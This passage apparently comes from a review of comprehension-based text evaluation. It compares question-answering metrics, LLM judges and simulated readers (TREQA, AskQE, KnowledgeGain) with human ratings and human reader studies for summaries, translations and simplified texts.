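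| Method | News | Medical articles | Reports | Bookings | Meetings | Interviews | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QAFactEval | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| AlignScore | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| MiniCheck | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| G-Eval | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| FineSurE | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

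QAFactEval does not come first in any domain and has the lowest average. It does best on news and medical articles, and on news it is slightly ahead of both model judges. The comparison is a little unfair to it, since its component models date from 2021 or earlier. The human standard may also favour the model judges. Before deciding whether a sentence was accurate, Min and colleagues' crowdworkers read a language model's arguments for and against it, along with the model's provisional verdict. This probably made their decisions more like a language model's.

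Newer models improve question-answering tests. *LongSumEval* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used current open models to write and answer questions in both directions, and kept the two scores separate. It compared the scores with human ratings on seven datasets, using Kendall's *τ*. For the accuracy of CNN and Daily Mail summaries, its larger model's correlation was 0.68 and QuestEval's was 0.57. For how well summaries covered long government reports, the larger model's correlation was 0.52 and QuestEval's was −0.36, so QuestEval tended to rank the better systems lower. For accuracy on the same reports, no method had a statistically significant correlation, and the highest was 0.30, from the older QAEval.

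The figures for government reports need some caution because they apparently describe rankings of only 12 systems. They are all multiples of 1/66, and 12 systems form 66 pairs. Nguyen and colleagues compared their test only with other question-answering tests, so it is unclear whether it would match AlignScore or a direct judge.

All these studies use human ratings as the standard. In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) instead used summaries that people had corrected with as few changes as possible. A good metric should score the corrected version higher, and its score should hardly change when a summary is reworded without changing its meaning. QuestEval's scores did not meaningfully improve after corrections. AlignScore, which had done very well in Min and colleagues' comparison, was too sensitive to harmless rewording. GPT-4o-mini, asked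 directly for a score, was the most reliable. It rated the corrected versions higher, and rewording had little effect on its scores.

But a direct judge may rely on its own knowledge instead of the source. Ramprasad and Wallace had GPT-4o-mini score summaries of Wikipedia articles that had been altered to include false claims. One summary repeated the false claim, and another gave the true fact, which the altered article no longer supported. The judge should have preferred the first, but it scored the second higher in about 3% of cases. With unaltered articles, it preferred the unsupported summary in 0.2% of cases. A simulated listener that answers from memory has the same weakness.

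*Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether metrics can tell small errors from large ones. The researchers took correct answers to general questions and had a language model add errors in four steps. In a text about American independence, the date first changes from July 4 to August 5, then the year changes from 1776 to 1781, and by the last step the text wrongly names Spain as the colonial ruler. Methods that check one claim at a time tracked the decline in accuracy better than language models that judged the whole answer.

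One of these methods, from the RAGAS toolkit, splits both the generated answer and the correct one into short claims. It measures how many of the generated claims are right and how many of the correct claims the generated answer contains. QuestEval makes the same two comparisons, but with questions instead of claims. Gharsallah and colleagues' 2025 experiments don't cover summaries, so they don't contradict the good results for direct judges on corrected summaries.

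### TREQA: ranking translations of long passages

Translation metrics such as COMET learn from ratings of single sentences, and people have rated far fewer long passages. Fernandes, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Understand Your Translations?*, therefore built TREQA, a question-answering test that needs no training on ratings. To compare several English translations of a passage, it works as follows:

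1. A language model writes questions and answers in English about key phrases, ideas and names in the source, the reference translation or both.
2. A language model answers each question from each candidate. In English texts, it has to copy a short phrase word for word.
3. The same model answers the questions again from the reference, or from the source if there is no reference. These new answers replace the ones from step 1.
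4. LERC, the answer-marking model trained on human ratings, compares each candidate's answers with the new key, and the candidate with the highest average wins.

The model can write the questions with or without access to the candidate translations. Without access, it has to predict which details a translator might get wrong, and a long passage contains too many to cover. If one translation has "a glass of water" and the other "a glass of wine", a model with access to both can write a question about what was in the glass. But the score then depends on which translations the model was given.

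Fernandes and colleagues tested TREQA on 180 pairs of translated paragraphs from literary works in six languages. The accuracy of a metric is the share of pairs in which it prefers the same translation as an expert, so guessing would give 50%. With a reference available, the results were:

| Metric | Questions written without seeing the candidates | Questions written with the candidates in view |
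|---|---|---|
| TREQA with GPT-4o | 59.4% | 65.0% |
| TREQA with Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 63.3% | 58.3% |
| TREQA with Qwen2.5-72B | 64.4% | 64.4% |

The comparison metrics that also used the reference scored 62.2% (COMET), 61.7% (its successor xCOMET) and 52.2% (chrF). MTEQA, the earlier question-answering test by Krubiński and colleagues, scored 43.3%. It was designed to compare whole systems, which Fernandes and colleagues say it does well.

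TREQA's best result is 2.8 percentage points above COMET's, or five of the 180 pairs. That result is the best of six settings, which average 62.5%, practically the same as COMET's accuracy. This is weak evidence that TREQA is better, but performing about as well as COMET is still impressive for a method that has never been trained to predict translation ratings.

On the second dataset, Par3Human, the experts had chosen between a human translation of a passage from a novel and Google Translate's version. Here the metrics had no reference. The strongest competitor was GEMBA-MQM, which has a language model list the errors in a translation and calculates a score from them:

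| Metric | German to English | French to English | Russian to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEMBA-MQM with Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 62.0% | 54.0% | 61.3% |
| Best TREQA setting for each language | 52.0% | 47.3% | 58.7% |
| xCOMET | 53.3% | 41.3% | 54.7% |

The direct judge beat TREQA in all three languages. For French, it was the only metric to do better than guessing. But on the literary paragraphs, its best accuracy was 55.0%, compared with 57.8% for TREQA's best setting without a reference. Neither method is clearly better overall, and the choice of language model often matters more than the choice of method.

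Showing the models the candidates helped in all nine combinations of model and language on Par3Human. On the literary paragraphs, the effect was inconsistent. Without a reference, it raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 43.9% to 56.7% but lowered Qwen's from 57.8% to 46.7%. Experts had marked the errors in these paragraphs, and their marks help explain Qwen's decline. When Qwen was shown the candidates, its answers resembled the marked passages more closely but contained fewer of them in full. Across all the settings, accuracy rose with the share of marked errors that the answers contained in full, so questions need to target the errors themselves.

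### Position bias and unstable questions

Before step 3 of TREQA, the model has already written an answer to each question. Fernandes and colleagues found that a model that sees the candidates often copies these answers from the first one, even though it is told to take them from the original passage. The answer key then contains the first candidate's mistakes. With these keys, accuracy rose sharply when the better translation came first and fell below 50% when the worse one did. Step 3, which answers the questions again from the reference, reduced this position bias because the answering model sees only one text at a time.

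The questions also vary between runs. A language model normally picks each word partly at random, but evaluators can switch this off to make results repeatable. Fernandes and colleagues did so and still got different questions on different computer set-ups, because of tiny differences in how graphics processors carry out calculations. When they turned the randomness back on and ran the test five times, one run reached nearly 70% on the literary paragraphs. That run had a lucky set of questions, which an evaluator couldn't have identified in advance. Showing the largest model the candidates reduced the variation between runs, probably because it then had fewer sensible questions to choose from.

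Working without a reference translation is harder because the model has to read a foreign text and answer in English. On standard reading questions about English passages, Qwen's word F₁ was 0.77 when it copied answers from the text and 0.46 when it had to use its own words. For German, Russian and Chinese passages, its F₁ in its own words was between 0.32 and 0.36. Much of this drop comes from longer answers rather than worse understanding, but longer answers are also harder to compare.

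### AskQE: deciding whether to trust a translation

TREQA picks the better of several translations. *AskQE* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) is a test for an English speaker who has only one translation of a text such as a health notice, can't read it, and needs to know whether it is safe to use.

GPT-4o first lists the facts in an English sentence, and an entailment model removes any that the sentence contradicts. Llama-3 70B then uses the remaining facts to write an average of between three and four questions about the sentence. Google Translate turns the translation back into English, and Llama answers the questions from both the original and this back-translation. If the answers differ, the translation may be wrong. The user can read the questions and both sets of answers in English, which is more informative than a single score.

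The back-translation can introduce its own errors. Ki and colleagues accept this because these errors would mostly make the test too cautious, and they think a good system is unlikely to hide an error in the original translation. That seems too optimistic for some errors. A translation program can often translate a misspelt word correctly, so the back-translation can hide a misspelling that the foreign reader would still see.

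To see which errors the test notices, Ki and colleagues created a dataset called ContraTICO. It contains texts about COVID-19 in Spanish, French, Hindi, Tagalog and Chinese, to which GPT-4o added one of eight kinds of errors:

- Minor errors: a misspelling, a changed word order, a synonym, a stronger or weaker adjective or adverb, or an added detail that the context already implies.
- Critical errors: an addition that changes the meaning, an omission, or an altered word or phrase.

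The test gave critical errors lower scores than minor ones in all five languages. The average word F₁ between the two sets of answers was 0.82 for misspellings and 0.50 for altered meanings.

Real errors were much harder to tell apart by severity. Ki and colleagues used BioMQM, a set of biomedical translations in which professional translators had marked the errors and their severity. The average F₁ fell only from 0.74 for translations with the mildest errors to 0.69 for those with critical ones. The order is right, but the difference is so small that a user can't learn much about a single translation from its score. AskQE's highest correlation with the professionals' judgements was also modest (Kendall's *τ* of 0.27), though none of the other metrics tested did better.

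Ki and colleagues also simulated the user's decision. A translation counted as acceptable if its worst error was minor, and a statistical model divided each metric's scores into "accept" and "reject". No people took part. The decisions were correct in the following shares of cases:

| Basis for the decision | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| AskQE, word F₁ | 75.8% |
| AskQE, similarity of sentence vectors | 63.8% |
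| Similarity of the original and the back-translation | 68.9% |
| xCOMET, without a reference | 63.8% |
| AskQE, reject if more than 1 answer differs | 42.2% |
| AskQE, reject if more than 3 answers differ | 68.4% |
| AskQE, reject if more than 5 answers differ | 74.2% |

The version that compares sentence vectors has the best correlation but doesn't make the best decisions. The last row is more worrying, because a rule that tolerates five differing answers was right 74.2% of the time, even though it must accept almost everything when there are only 3.4 questions per text on average. Most of the translations were evidently acceptable, and a user who accepted all of them without any test would probably have done about as well as with the best version of AskQE. For health information, the share of dangerous translations a test stops and the number of good ones it blocks matter much more than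 its overall accuracy.

### What agreement with raters proves

When a comprehension test disagrees with raters, the test may be wrong, or the raters may have judged something the test doesn't measure. An expert comparing two translations of a novel may prefer one for its rhythm, although both tell the same story. TREQA's questions are mostly about content, so its choice in such a case would be no better than chance. A direct judge can count clumsy style as an error, which may partly explain why it did better on Par3Human.

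Differences in style probably don't explain all of TREQA's disagreements with the experts. Suppose a perfect test of content always agrees with the experts when two translations differ in content, and is right half the time when they differ only in style. If style alone decides a share *s* of the pairs, the test's accuracy is 1 − *s*/2. For an accuracy of 65%, style would have to decide 70% of the pairs, which seems too high for machine translations in which experts had marked many errors. Fernandes and colleagues also found mistakes by TREQA when they read through the failures. Some questions missed the translation errors or repeated them, and some answers had no support in the text. In other cases, the experts' preference was itself unclear.

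Texts with known errors avoid this ambiguity. QuestEval's failure to give higher scores to corrected summaries can't be due to a difference in taste, since those summaries were edited to be more accurate. But errors added by a program may be easier to find than natural ones, as the gap between results on ContraTICO and BioMQM suggests.

A metric can also agree closely with raters without checking any facts if many summaries in the dataset are easy to judge from superficial features. Ramprasad and Wallace trained a small classifier to predict human labels from such features, including how many words a summary shares with its source. They then sorted new summaries by how well the classifier did on them. Every metric they tested agreed best with people on the summaries the classifier handled well, and QuestEval did much worse on the others.

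Raters can also be wrong about how much a text conveys, as Pfafflin's readers were. When the test and the raters disagree about a text, an evaluator can find out which is right by giving the same questions to people who have read only that text. If most readers of the hospital notice answer that they may eat breakfast, the translation has failed, even if the raters scored it highly.

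## Does a simulated listener understand what a human reader would?

Most recent comprehension tests use a language model as the listener. The model is a fair substitute for a human reader only if it fails on the texts that people fail on, but it may well answer questions correctly about a text that a person would not understand.

A model used as the listener may already have the answer from its training data. Oh and Linzen (2025) estimate in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* that an English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while Meta trained Llama 3 on as many as 15 trillion. Many readers don't know that Elvis Presley was born in Tupelo, but a model can often name the town even if a bad translation has lost it.

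Models also read more thoroughly than people do. They can search the exact wording of everything earlier in the text while answering, whereas people forget. Readers often stumble over the sentence "The old man the boat" because they take "the old man" as the subject, when "man" is the verb. Models' word probabilities predict only mild difficulty there. Models also have less trouble with garbled text. *Unnatural Error Correction* (2023) found that GPT-4 could restore scrambled text almost perfectly. People can recognise scrambled words from their shape and context, as *Word Form Matters* (2025) explains, but a reader may give up on a page of them.

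A more capable model is not necessarily a better stand-in for a human reader. According to Oh and Linzen, as language models got better at predicting the next word, they used to match human reading times more closely. In studies since about 2022, further gains in accuracy have made the match worse. A no-text baseline, in which the model answers the questions without seeing the text, can't show whether the model read the text more carefully than a person would.

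### Measuring what a reader learns

*KNOWLEDGEGAIN* (Soós, Jiang and Wu, 2026) introduces a simulated reader meant to avoid these problems and compares it with real readers. The source is the abstract of a research paper, and the candidate is usually a news article about the research. Readers answer six multiple-choice questions, read the candidate, and then answer the same questions again without looking back. Two questions are true-or-false, two ask for facts stated in the abstract, and two require an inference. Every question includes the option "I do not know the answer", which the researchers count as wrong but record separately.

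The KnowledgeGain score is the reader's accuracy after reading minus the accuracy before:

Raw gain = *A*(after) − *A*(before)

This builds a no-text baseline into each reader's score. But readers who already know most of the answers can't gain much, so Soós and colleagues also calculate a normalised gain, which Hake popularised in 1998 in research on physics teaching. It divides the raw gain by the largest gain that was still possible:

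*g* = [*A*(after) − *A*(before)] / [1 − *A*(before)]

Three invented readers show how the measures differ:

| Reader | Correct before | Correct after | Raw gain | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Ben | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Carla | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 | −0.17 | −1.00 |

Ana learned three answers and Ben only two, but Ben has the higher normalised gain because he learned every answer he didn't already know. Carla's single lost answer cancels out Ben's perfect score in an average. The researchers have to leave out any reader who knew all six answers beforehand, because the formula would divide by zero.

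Answering the questions first also tells people what to look for in the text. Someone reading a news article normally doesn't get this hint, so they would probably learn less than these scores suggest. Pfafflin avoided this problem by measuring the baseline on a separate group.

### News, abstracts and tweets

In their first study, Soós and colleagues tested 30 science and engineering undergraduates on 30 research topics. Each topic had an abstract, an article from the website ScienceAlert, and a post or thread from X. A language model wrote 180 questions from the abstracts, and the researchers checked them. Each of three groups of ten students read abstracts on ten topics, news articles on another ten, and X posts or threads on the rest. The groups rotated so that every topic appeared in all three forms.

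| Text | Correct before | Correct after | Raw gain, in points | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News article | 21.7% | 80.3% | 58.6 | 168 seconds |
| Abstract | 21.2% | 75.2% | 54.0 | 92 seconds |
| Tweet or thread | 21.8% | 48.6% | 26.7 | 36 seconds |

The students learned about half as much from the tweets as from the other texts, a statistically significant difference. They learned more from the news articles than from the abstracts, but that difference was not significant. Soós and colleagues think the higher gain from news justifies the longer reading time, but these students may have learned just as much from the abstracts in little more than half the time. People without scientific training would probably find the abstracts harder.

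The study shows that the score can detect a large difference in content, but that is an easy test to pass. The questions came from the abstracts, and a tweet leaves out most of an abstract's content, so a word count would also have separated the tweets from the rest. Developers more often need to choose between two articles of similar length and quality.

### Making a model answer like a student

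The simulated reader uses GPT-4o-mini and has four main parts:

- **Personas.** Soós and colleagues sorted the 30 students into five types according to their answers. Eight were "heavy abstainers", whose simulated versions choose "I do not know" unless the answer is obvious. Another fifteen remembered only the gist, three guessed confidently, and four were "overconfident misreaders". The prompt for this last type tells the model to mix up a key detail, such as whether something increased or decreased.
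- **A short memory trace.** The model reads the article and writes two versions of what a reader might remember, with a probability for each. A program picks one, and the model has to answer from that version without seeing the article again.
- **An "I do not know" option.** The model can abstain like the students. Before it reads the article, the program also records an abstention for any question that the model classes as too technical or unfamiliar for the persona.
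- **Stated probabilities.** Instead of picking an answer, the model states how likely the reader is to choose various options, and the program draws one at random. If the model gives the right answer 50%, a wrong one 30% and "I do not know" 20%, a hundred simulated readers will divide in roughly those proportions. A model that simply picks the likeliest option could give the same answer a hundred times.

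The researchers then adjusted the settings until the simulated readers' mix of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions was as close as possible to the students'. They measured the remaining mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. To find out what each part contributed, they added the parts one at a time:

| Version | Correct | Wrong | "I do not know" | Divergence overall | Divergence per question | Correlation with human gain |
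|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 35.2% | 40.7% | 24.1% | – | – | – |
| Model answers directly | 91.6% | 8.4% | 0% | 4.953 | 5.099 | −0.063 |
| Personas added | 90.2% | 9.8% | 0% | 4.897 | 4.975 | −0.044 |
| Memory trace added | 77.6% | 22.4% | 0% | 4.613 | 4.183 | 0.065 |
| "I do not know" added | 52.9% | 8.5% | 38.6% | 0.381 | 3.653 | 0.272 |
| Stated probabilities added | 38.2% | 31.0% | 30.8% | 0.023 | 1.934 | 0.263 |

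Telling the model what kind of student to be made almost no difference. The memory trace helped somewhat, but the model still answered more than three quarters of the questions correctly. Its mix of answers resembled the students' only with the last two parts.

The drop in overall divergence from 4.953 to 0.023 overstates the improvement. The first three versions never abstained, while people sometimes did, and the divergence is infinite when a model gives zero probability to something people do. The published figures match a calculation that replaces this zero with one in a billion. Replacing it with one in a thousand would give the first version a divergence of about 1.6.

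The divergence per question is still high in the final version, since a simulator can match the students' average and still be wrong about individual questions. If 90% of students answer one question correctly and 10% answer another correctly, a simulator that is right half the time on both has the right average. Some of the mismatch is probably due to chance, since only ten students answered each question after reading each kind of text. But the simulated gains correlated only weakly with the human ones, at 0.27 or less. Having the simulator state probabilities brought its mix of answers much closer to the students' but did not improve this correlation.

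The final simulator imitated the students best when both had read news articles or abstracts. Before reading, it still answered more questions correctly than the students did, and after reading tweets it abstained too often. Both errors make the simulated gain from reading too small. Soós and colleagues had calibrated the simulator on the same students, so a fairer test needed new readers and new articles.

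### Did people learn more from the new articles?

For the second study, Soós and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to write science news, using only example articles from which the simulated readers had learned something. They compared its articles with baseline articles that the same model drafted and then revised without extra training. People recruited online answered the questions before and after reading articles on 20 topics, which gave 640 pairs of scores.

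| Measure | Baseline | New system | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after reading | 0.855 | 0.881 | .032 |
| Raw gain | 0.446 | 0.457 | .695 |
| Normalised gain | 0.719 | 0.777 | .048 |
| Normalised gain of simulated readers | 0.330 | 0.378 | .040 |

People preferred the new system's article in 87.0% of direct comparisons, but the difference in how much they learned was much smaller. The difference of 0.011 in raw gain amounts to one extra correct answer for every fifteen articles, with six questions per article, and could easily be due to chance.

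Normalised gain did improve significantly, but only barely, and a separate analysis of it had to leave out the 62 cases in which people knew all the answers beforehand. Soós and colleagues introduced normalised gain as a check on the raw score, then used it as their main measure of learning. This was reasonable because many readers started with high scores and had little room to improve. However, there is still little evidence of a benefit in the number of facts learned.

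The comparison also can't show that the simulated readers chose good training examples. The new system was trained and the baseline was not, so training on unselected articles might have helped people just as much. Soós and colleagues did train a version on unselected articles, but they compared the two trained versions only on simulated readers, whose raw gain was 0.149 without selection and 0.168 with it.

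The simulator correctly predicted which of the two systems people would learn more from, but a random guess would have been right half the time. It also underestimated people's normalised gain by about half. For individual topics, the simulated and human gains were only weakly correlated. Soós and colleagues recommend using the simulator during development, not as a replacement for human readers.

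### Could a cheaper score have predicted the gain?

Soós and colleagues also calculated overlap metrics between the 40 articles and their abstracts, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rate the articles. They then compared these scores with people's normalised gain:

| Score | Spearman's *ρ* with human gain |
|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.177 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.296 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.205 |
| BLEU | 0.267 |
| BERTScore | 0.232 |
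| Model judge, accuracy | 0.291 |
| Model judge, completeness | −0.016 |
| Model judge, relevance | 0.033 |
| Model judge, clarity | 0.089 |
| Model judge, expected gain | 0.168 |

The paper states that ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and BLEU have almost no association with human gain, but ROUGE-2 and BLEU have two of the three highest values in its own table. Their high values are not very surprising, because the questions came from the abstracts, and an article that repeats an abstract's phrases is likely to contain the answers.

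None of the correlations is statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for ROUGE-2 runs from −0.06 to 0.62, so the true relationship could be absent or fairly strong. The data therefore don't establish that KnowledgeGain measures something the older metrics miss. The simulator's correlation with human gain in the first study was no higher than the strongest of these, although that study used different texts and readers.

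The model judge did no better when given the questions and asked to estimate how many a reader could answer. It also chose the new system's article on only 11 of the 20 topics, although people strongly preferred that system.

### When people hesitate and models don't

Reference games offer a simpler comparison, because a person and a model can read the same short description and make the same choice. Su, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Reasoning about Fine-grained Attribute Phrases using Reference Games*, used pairs of aeroplane photographs and short phrases such as "propeller on the nose". With phrases written by people, human listeners found the right photograph almost every time and the better of two model listeners 86% of the time. With phrases written by a model, the order was reversed. The table shows the results for the top phrase on 100 pairs:

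| Model that wrote the phrases | Model listeners correct | People correct | People undecided | People wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saw only the target | 83–84% | 68% | 18% | 14% |
| Saw both photographs | 92–94% | 82% | 13% | 5% |

Three people judged each phrase and could answer "not sure". A phrase is "undecided" if no two of them chose the same photograph. Su and colleagues don't report the figures in the last two columns directly, but those figures can be calculated from the accuracy people would have reached by guessing in the undecided cases.

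People chose the wrong photograph slightly less often than the models did, but their accuracy was lower because they often declined to choose, while the models always had to. One phrase mentioned "concrete" when the target photograph showed yellowish grass and the other showed green grass. The model listeners matched the phrase to the target, but people tended to find it unclear. A model that has to choose can therefore make a bad description look successful, which agrees with the large effect of the "I do not know" option in Soós and colleagues' simulator.

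However, a listener that overestimates every description may still pick out the best ones. Su and colleagues had a model write ten phrases for each photograph and a model listener choose among them. People were correct 68% of the time with the phrase the writing model ranked first, and 94% of the time with the phrase the listener chose. When the writing model saw both photographs, using the listener's choice raised people's accuracy from 82% to 95%.

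Of the two model listeners, the one that was slightly more accurate on human phrases (86% against 84%) was worse at choosing phrases that people understood. Its choices raised people's accuracy to only 87%, while the other listener's raised it to 94%. Su and colleagues suspect that the more accurate listener had adapted too closely to the way people write. Accuracy on human texts is therefore an unreliable guide when choosing a listener for machine-written ones.

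### A bird that only the model recognised

Teneggi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Explanations with Human Communication*, tested whether texts tuned to a model listener also help people. Their system describes a bird with six short claims, such as "yellow belly", and the listener must name the species an image classifier predicted. The simplest version only tries to make true claims. Two tuned versions also learned to help a model listener name the species, and one favoured claims about the head, colour and pattern, which people may find easier to use than details of the bill.

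Forty people first studied photographs of five species and then identified birds from the descriptions alone. Overall, they did better with the tuned descriptions than with the simplest ones, and best with those that favoured head, colour and pattern. But the results for single species are less reassuring. The table covers the three species that Teneggi and colleagues discuss in detail, and each human figure rests on about 32 answers:

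| Species | Listener | Tuned description | Tuned, favouring head, colour and pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| American goldfinch | Model | 100% | 96% |
| | People | 52% | 79% |
| Wilson's warbler | Model | 83% | 96% |
| | People | 60% | 36% |
| Black-and-white warbler | Model | 100% | 87% |
| | People | 71% | 94% |

In all three cases, the models did better with one description and people with the other. The tuned description of the goldfinch mentioned its yellow belly but not its black wings or forehead, so people could easily mistake the bird for a Wilson's warbler, which is also yellow. The model listener was trained together with the system that wrote the descriptions. Teneggi and colleagues suggest that such a system may succeed by making much the same claims about every bird of a species, and a listener can learn to recognise those claims even if they would not identify the bird to anyone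 else.

Teneggi and colleagues conclude that if model listeners are accurate, people will be too. Their overall results support tuning texts to a listener. But they chose the five species because the model listeners identified them well, so the study can't show whether people also struggle with the birds that the models often misidentify.

### Do models and people find the same questions hard?

One result seems to support simulated listeners more strongly. In *Automatic Generation and Evaluation of Reading Comprehension Test Items*, Säuberli and Clematide (2024) gave six native speakers and GPT-4 questions about simplified German news articles, first without the article and then with it. GPT-4 was more accurate than the people both times, but reading the article improved accuracy by a similar amount for both. On questions written by people, accuracy rose by 0.29 for the human readers and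 by 0.27 for GPT-4.

When GPT-4 was given the article, its answers also agreed with each person's about as well as the people's answers agreed with one another (average kappa 0.72 and 0.68, respectively). However, the articles were written for learners of German, so native speakers should have had little trouble with them, and listeners who get nearly everything right will agree. A simulated listener for a comprehension test also needs to get things wrong when people do.

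Larger studies of school tests have found much less agreement on difficulty. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (Balog and Bakken, 2026) compared six language models with 2,359 Norwegian pupils in grades 4 to 6, who gave 71,789 answers to questions about short texts. The pupils got 69% right. The models got between 96% and 99% right, although each was told to answer as a typical pupil of 10 or 11 who might make mistakes. The newer and more capable models generally matched the pupils less closely, and random guessing produced a more realistic spread of scores than the models did.

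Balog and Bakken then limited what the models could remember, much as Soós and colleagues had done. In one version, the model noted up to four facts from the text and answered from those alone. This brought the best model's average score to within about three percentage points of the pupils'. Keeping randomly chosen facts worked about as well as keeping the most important ones, which suggests that the limit itself mattered rather than the choice of facts.

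The simulated pupils again matched the real pupils' average score but did not fail on the same questions. When the real pupils were split into two halves, the difficulty of each question for one half correlated at 0.895 with its difficulty for the other. The best simulated pupils, which could look up two facts for each question, reached a correlation of 0.455 with the real ones. This is hardly better than the 0.409 for random guessing, which presumably scores so high because true-or-false questions are easier to guess than those with several boxes to tick. Prompting the models to act like pupils, without a memory limit, gave at most 0.326.

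Other studies point the same way:

- Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?*, tested 11 models on 489 questions from American school assessments. They asked the models to answer like an average student in grade 4, 8 or 12, but no combination of model and prompt matched the students across all grades and both subjects.
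- Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, asked more than 20 models to estimate how hard examination questions were for students. The models agreed more with one another than with the students' results. The questions that the models themselves got wrong were an even poorer guide to what students found hard.
- Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025), in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, compared the probabilities that 18 models gave to each answer with the shares of people who chose it. For the set of reading questions with the best results, the correlation for the correct answer was between 0.32 and 0.56. Only a few very large models predicted people's choices better than a simple rule that treated all the wrong answers as equally tempting.

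The last finding matters most for misleading texts. To predict that readers of the hospital notice will eat breakfast, a simulated listener has to make the same mistake they do, not just as many mistakes. Li and colleagues found that models resemble one another, so a panel of different models may not be much better than a single simulated listener.

These studies mostly compare questions about well-written texts, whereas an evaluator usually asks the same questions about several candidate texts. A simulated listener might misjudge which questions are hard and still detect that one candidate leaves out an answer. Su and colleagues' results suggest that comparing candidates this way can work well when they differ clearly.

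Models can imitate people's mistakes more closely when the prompt lists what a person can't do. For *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a test of 15 fraction problems that 536 pupils had taken. They divided the task into five skills, such as borrowing from a whole number, and told each simulated pupil which skills it had and which it lacked. In the best of eight set-ups, the rank correlation between the problems' difficulty for models and for pupils rose from 0.24 to 0.86 when the skills were combined at random, and to 0.90 when each combination was as common as among the real pupils.

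Fifteen problems are few, and fractions are unusually easy to divide into separate skills. Understanding a notice or a news article depends on vocabulary, background knowledge, attention and memory together, so a similar profile of a reader would be much harder to write. An evaluator would also need answers from real readers to check it.

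## Do people understand more from the texts they call helpful?

A patient may call a hospital notice helpful and still not understand that it tells them to skip breakfast before a blood test. A person's helpfulness judgement, their comprehension score and a simulated listener's score are therefore three separate measurements.

Readers can rate a text higher or lower than their comprehension scores would suggest. Pfafflin's readers largely understood translations that they called inadequate. Soós and colleagues' readers preferred the new system's news articles in 87% of comparisons but learned hardly any more from them. One likely reason is that a fluent text makes people confident whether or not they have understood it. People who have read the source also find it hard to notice what a newcomer would miss. And a text can be accurate and clear but useless to a reader who wanted to know something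 else.

### Simplified texts and confident readers

*LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025) reports a large trial at Google that measured both comprehension and confidence. The trial used 31 short, difficult texts on medical research, biology, law, finance, literature, philosophy, aerospace and computing. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, rewrote each text in simpler words. Its instructions had gone through 824 rounds of automatic revision, which rewarded readability and penalised lost, added or distorted information.

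The researchers wrote two multiple-choice questions per text, with five options each, without looking at the simplified versions. They then assigned 4,563 people at random to read the original, the simplified version or both. Half of the groups could look back at the text while answering. After each question, people rated their confidence in their answer, and after each text they rated how easy the two questions had been. The table compares readers of the simplified and original texts who could look back:

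| Measure | Change with the simplified text | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | +3.9 points, from 44.3% to 48.2% | 1.6 to 6.3 |
| Confidence, from −2 to 2 | +0.24 | 0.21 to 0.27 |
| Ease, from −2 to 2 | +0.33 | 0.28 to 0.38 |

All three measures improved, and the gain in correct answers was about the same when people couldn't look back at the text. But readers of the simplified texts still got more than half of the questions wrong. Guidroz and colleagues suspect that some paid participants hurried, which would lower every group's scores.

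Confidence and comprehension differ more clearly when the results are split by subject. Accuracy rose by 14.6 points for medical research, 5.5 for finance, 3.8 each for aerospace and computing, and 3.5 for law. Each subject had about 800 readers, so the overall gain of 3.9 points implies that accuracy fell by an average of about 2 points in the other two subjects, which were biology and a combined category of literature and philosophy. A fall that small could easily be chance, but readers' confidence in their answers rose significantly in both subjects.

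Guidroz and colleagues conclude that gains in confidence are a poor proxy for gains in comprehension. They also describe the accuracy gains as modest compared with the gains in confidence and ease, but this is less certain because the units differ. A rise of 0.24 on a scale four points wide is 6% of the range, not much more than the accuracy gain of 3.9 points out of 100.

Simplification can also introduce an error that neither measure detects. One medical text described a lung disease as "increasingly recognized", meaning doctors notice it more often. The simplified version called it "more common", which is a different claim. The biggest improvement in the trial, 38 points, was on a question about this text. It asked what happens to the patient's lungs, so a reader could answer it correctly and still have a false belief about how the disease is spreading.

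### Ratings and answers for the same summaries

Medical journals often publish plain-language summaries of research for people without medical training. *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?* (Guo, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) compares 50 such summaries written by people with versions written by GPT-4. GPT-4 wrote six summaries of each research abstract. One had no particular emphasis, four each emphasised one quality (simplicity, informativeness, coherence or faithfulness), and one emphasised all four qualities.

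The researchers recruited 150 people online who had no medical training and collected 1,346 complete sets of responses. After reading a summary, people answered three multiple-choice questions about the study's motivation, methods and results. They also rated the summary's simplicity and coherence. The summary then disappeared, and they wrote down what they remembered. Finally, they saw the summary beside the original abstract and rated its informativeness, its faithfulness, and whether it had added useful background.

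Readers rated the human and GPT-4 summaries about equally, except that the version emphasising informativeness scored significantly lower for background. But readers answered significantly more questions correctly after reading the human summaries. Someone choosing by ratings would therefore have missed a difference in comprehension.

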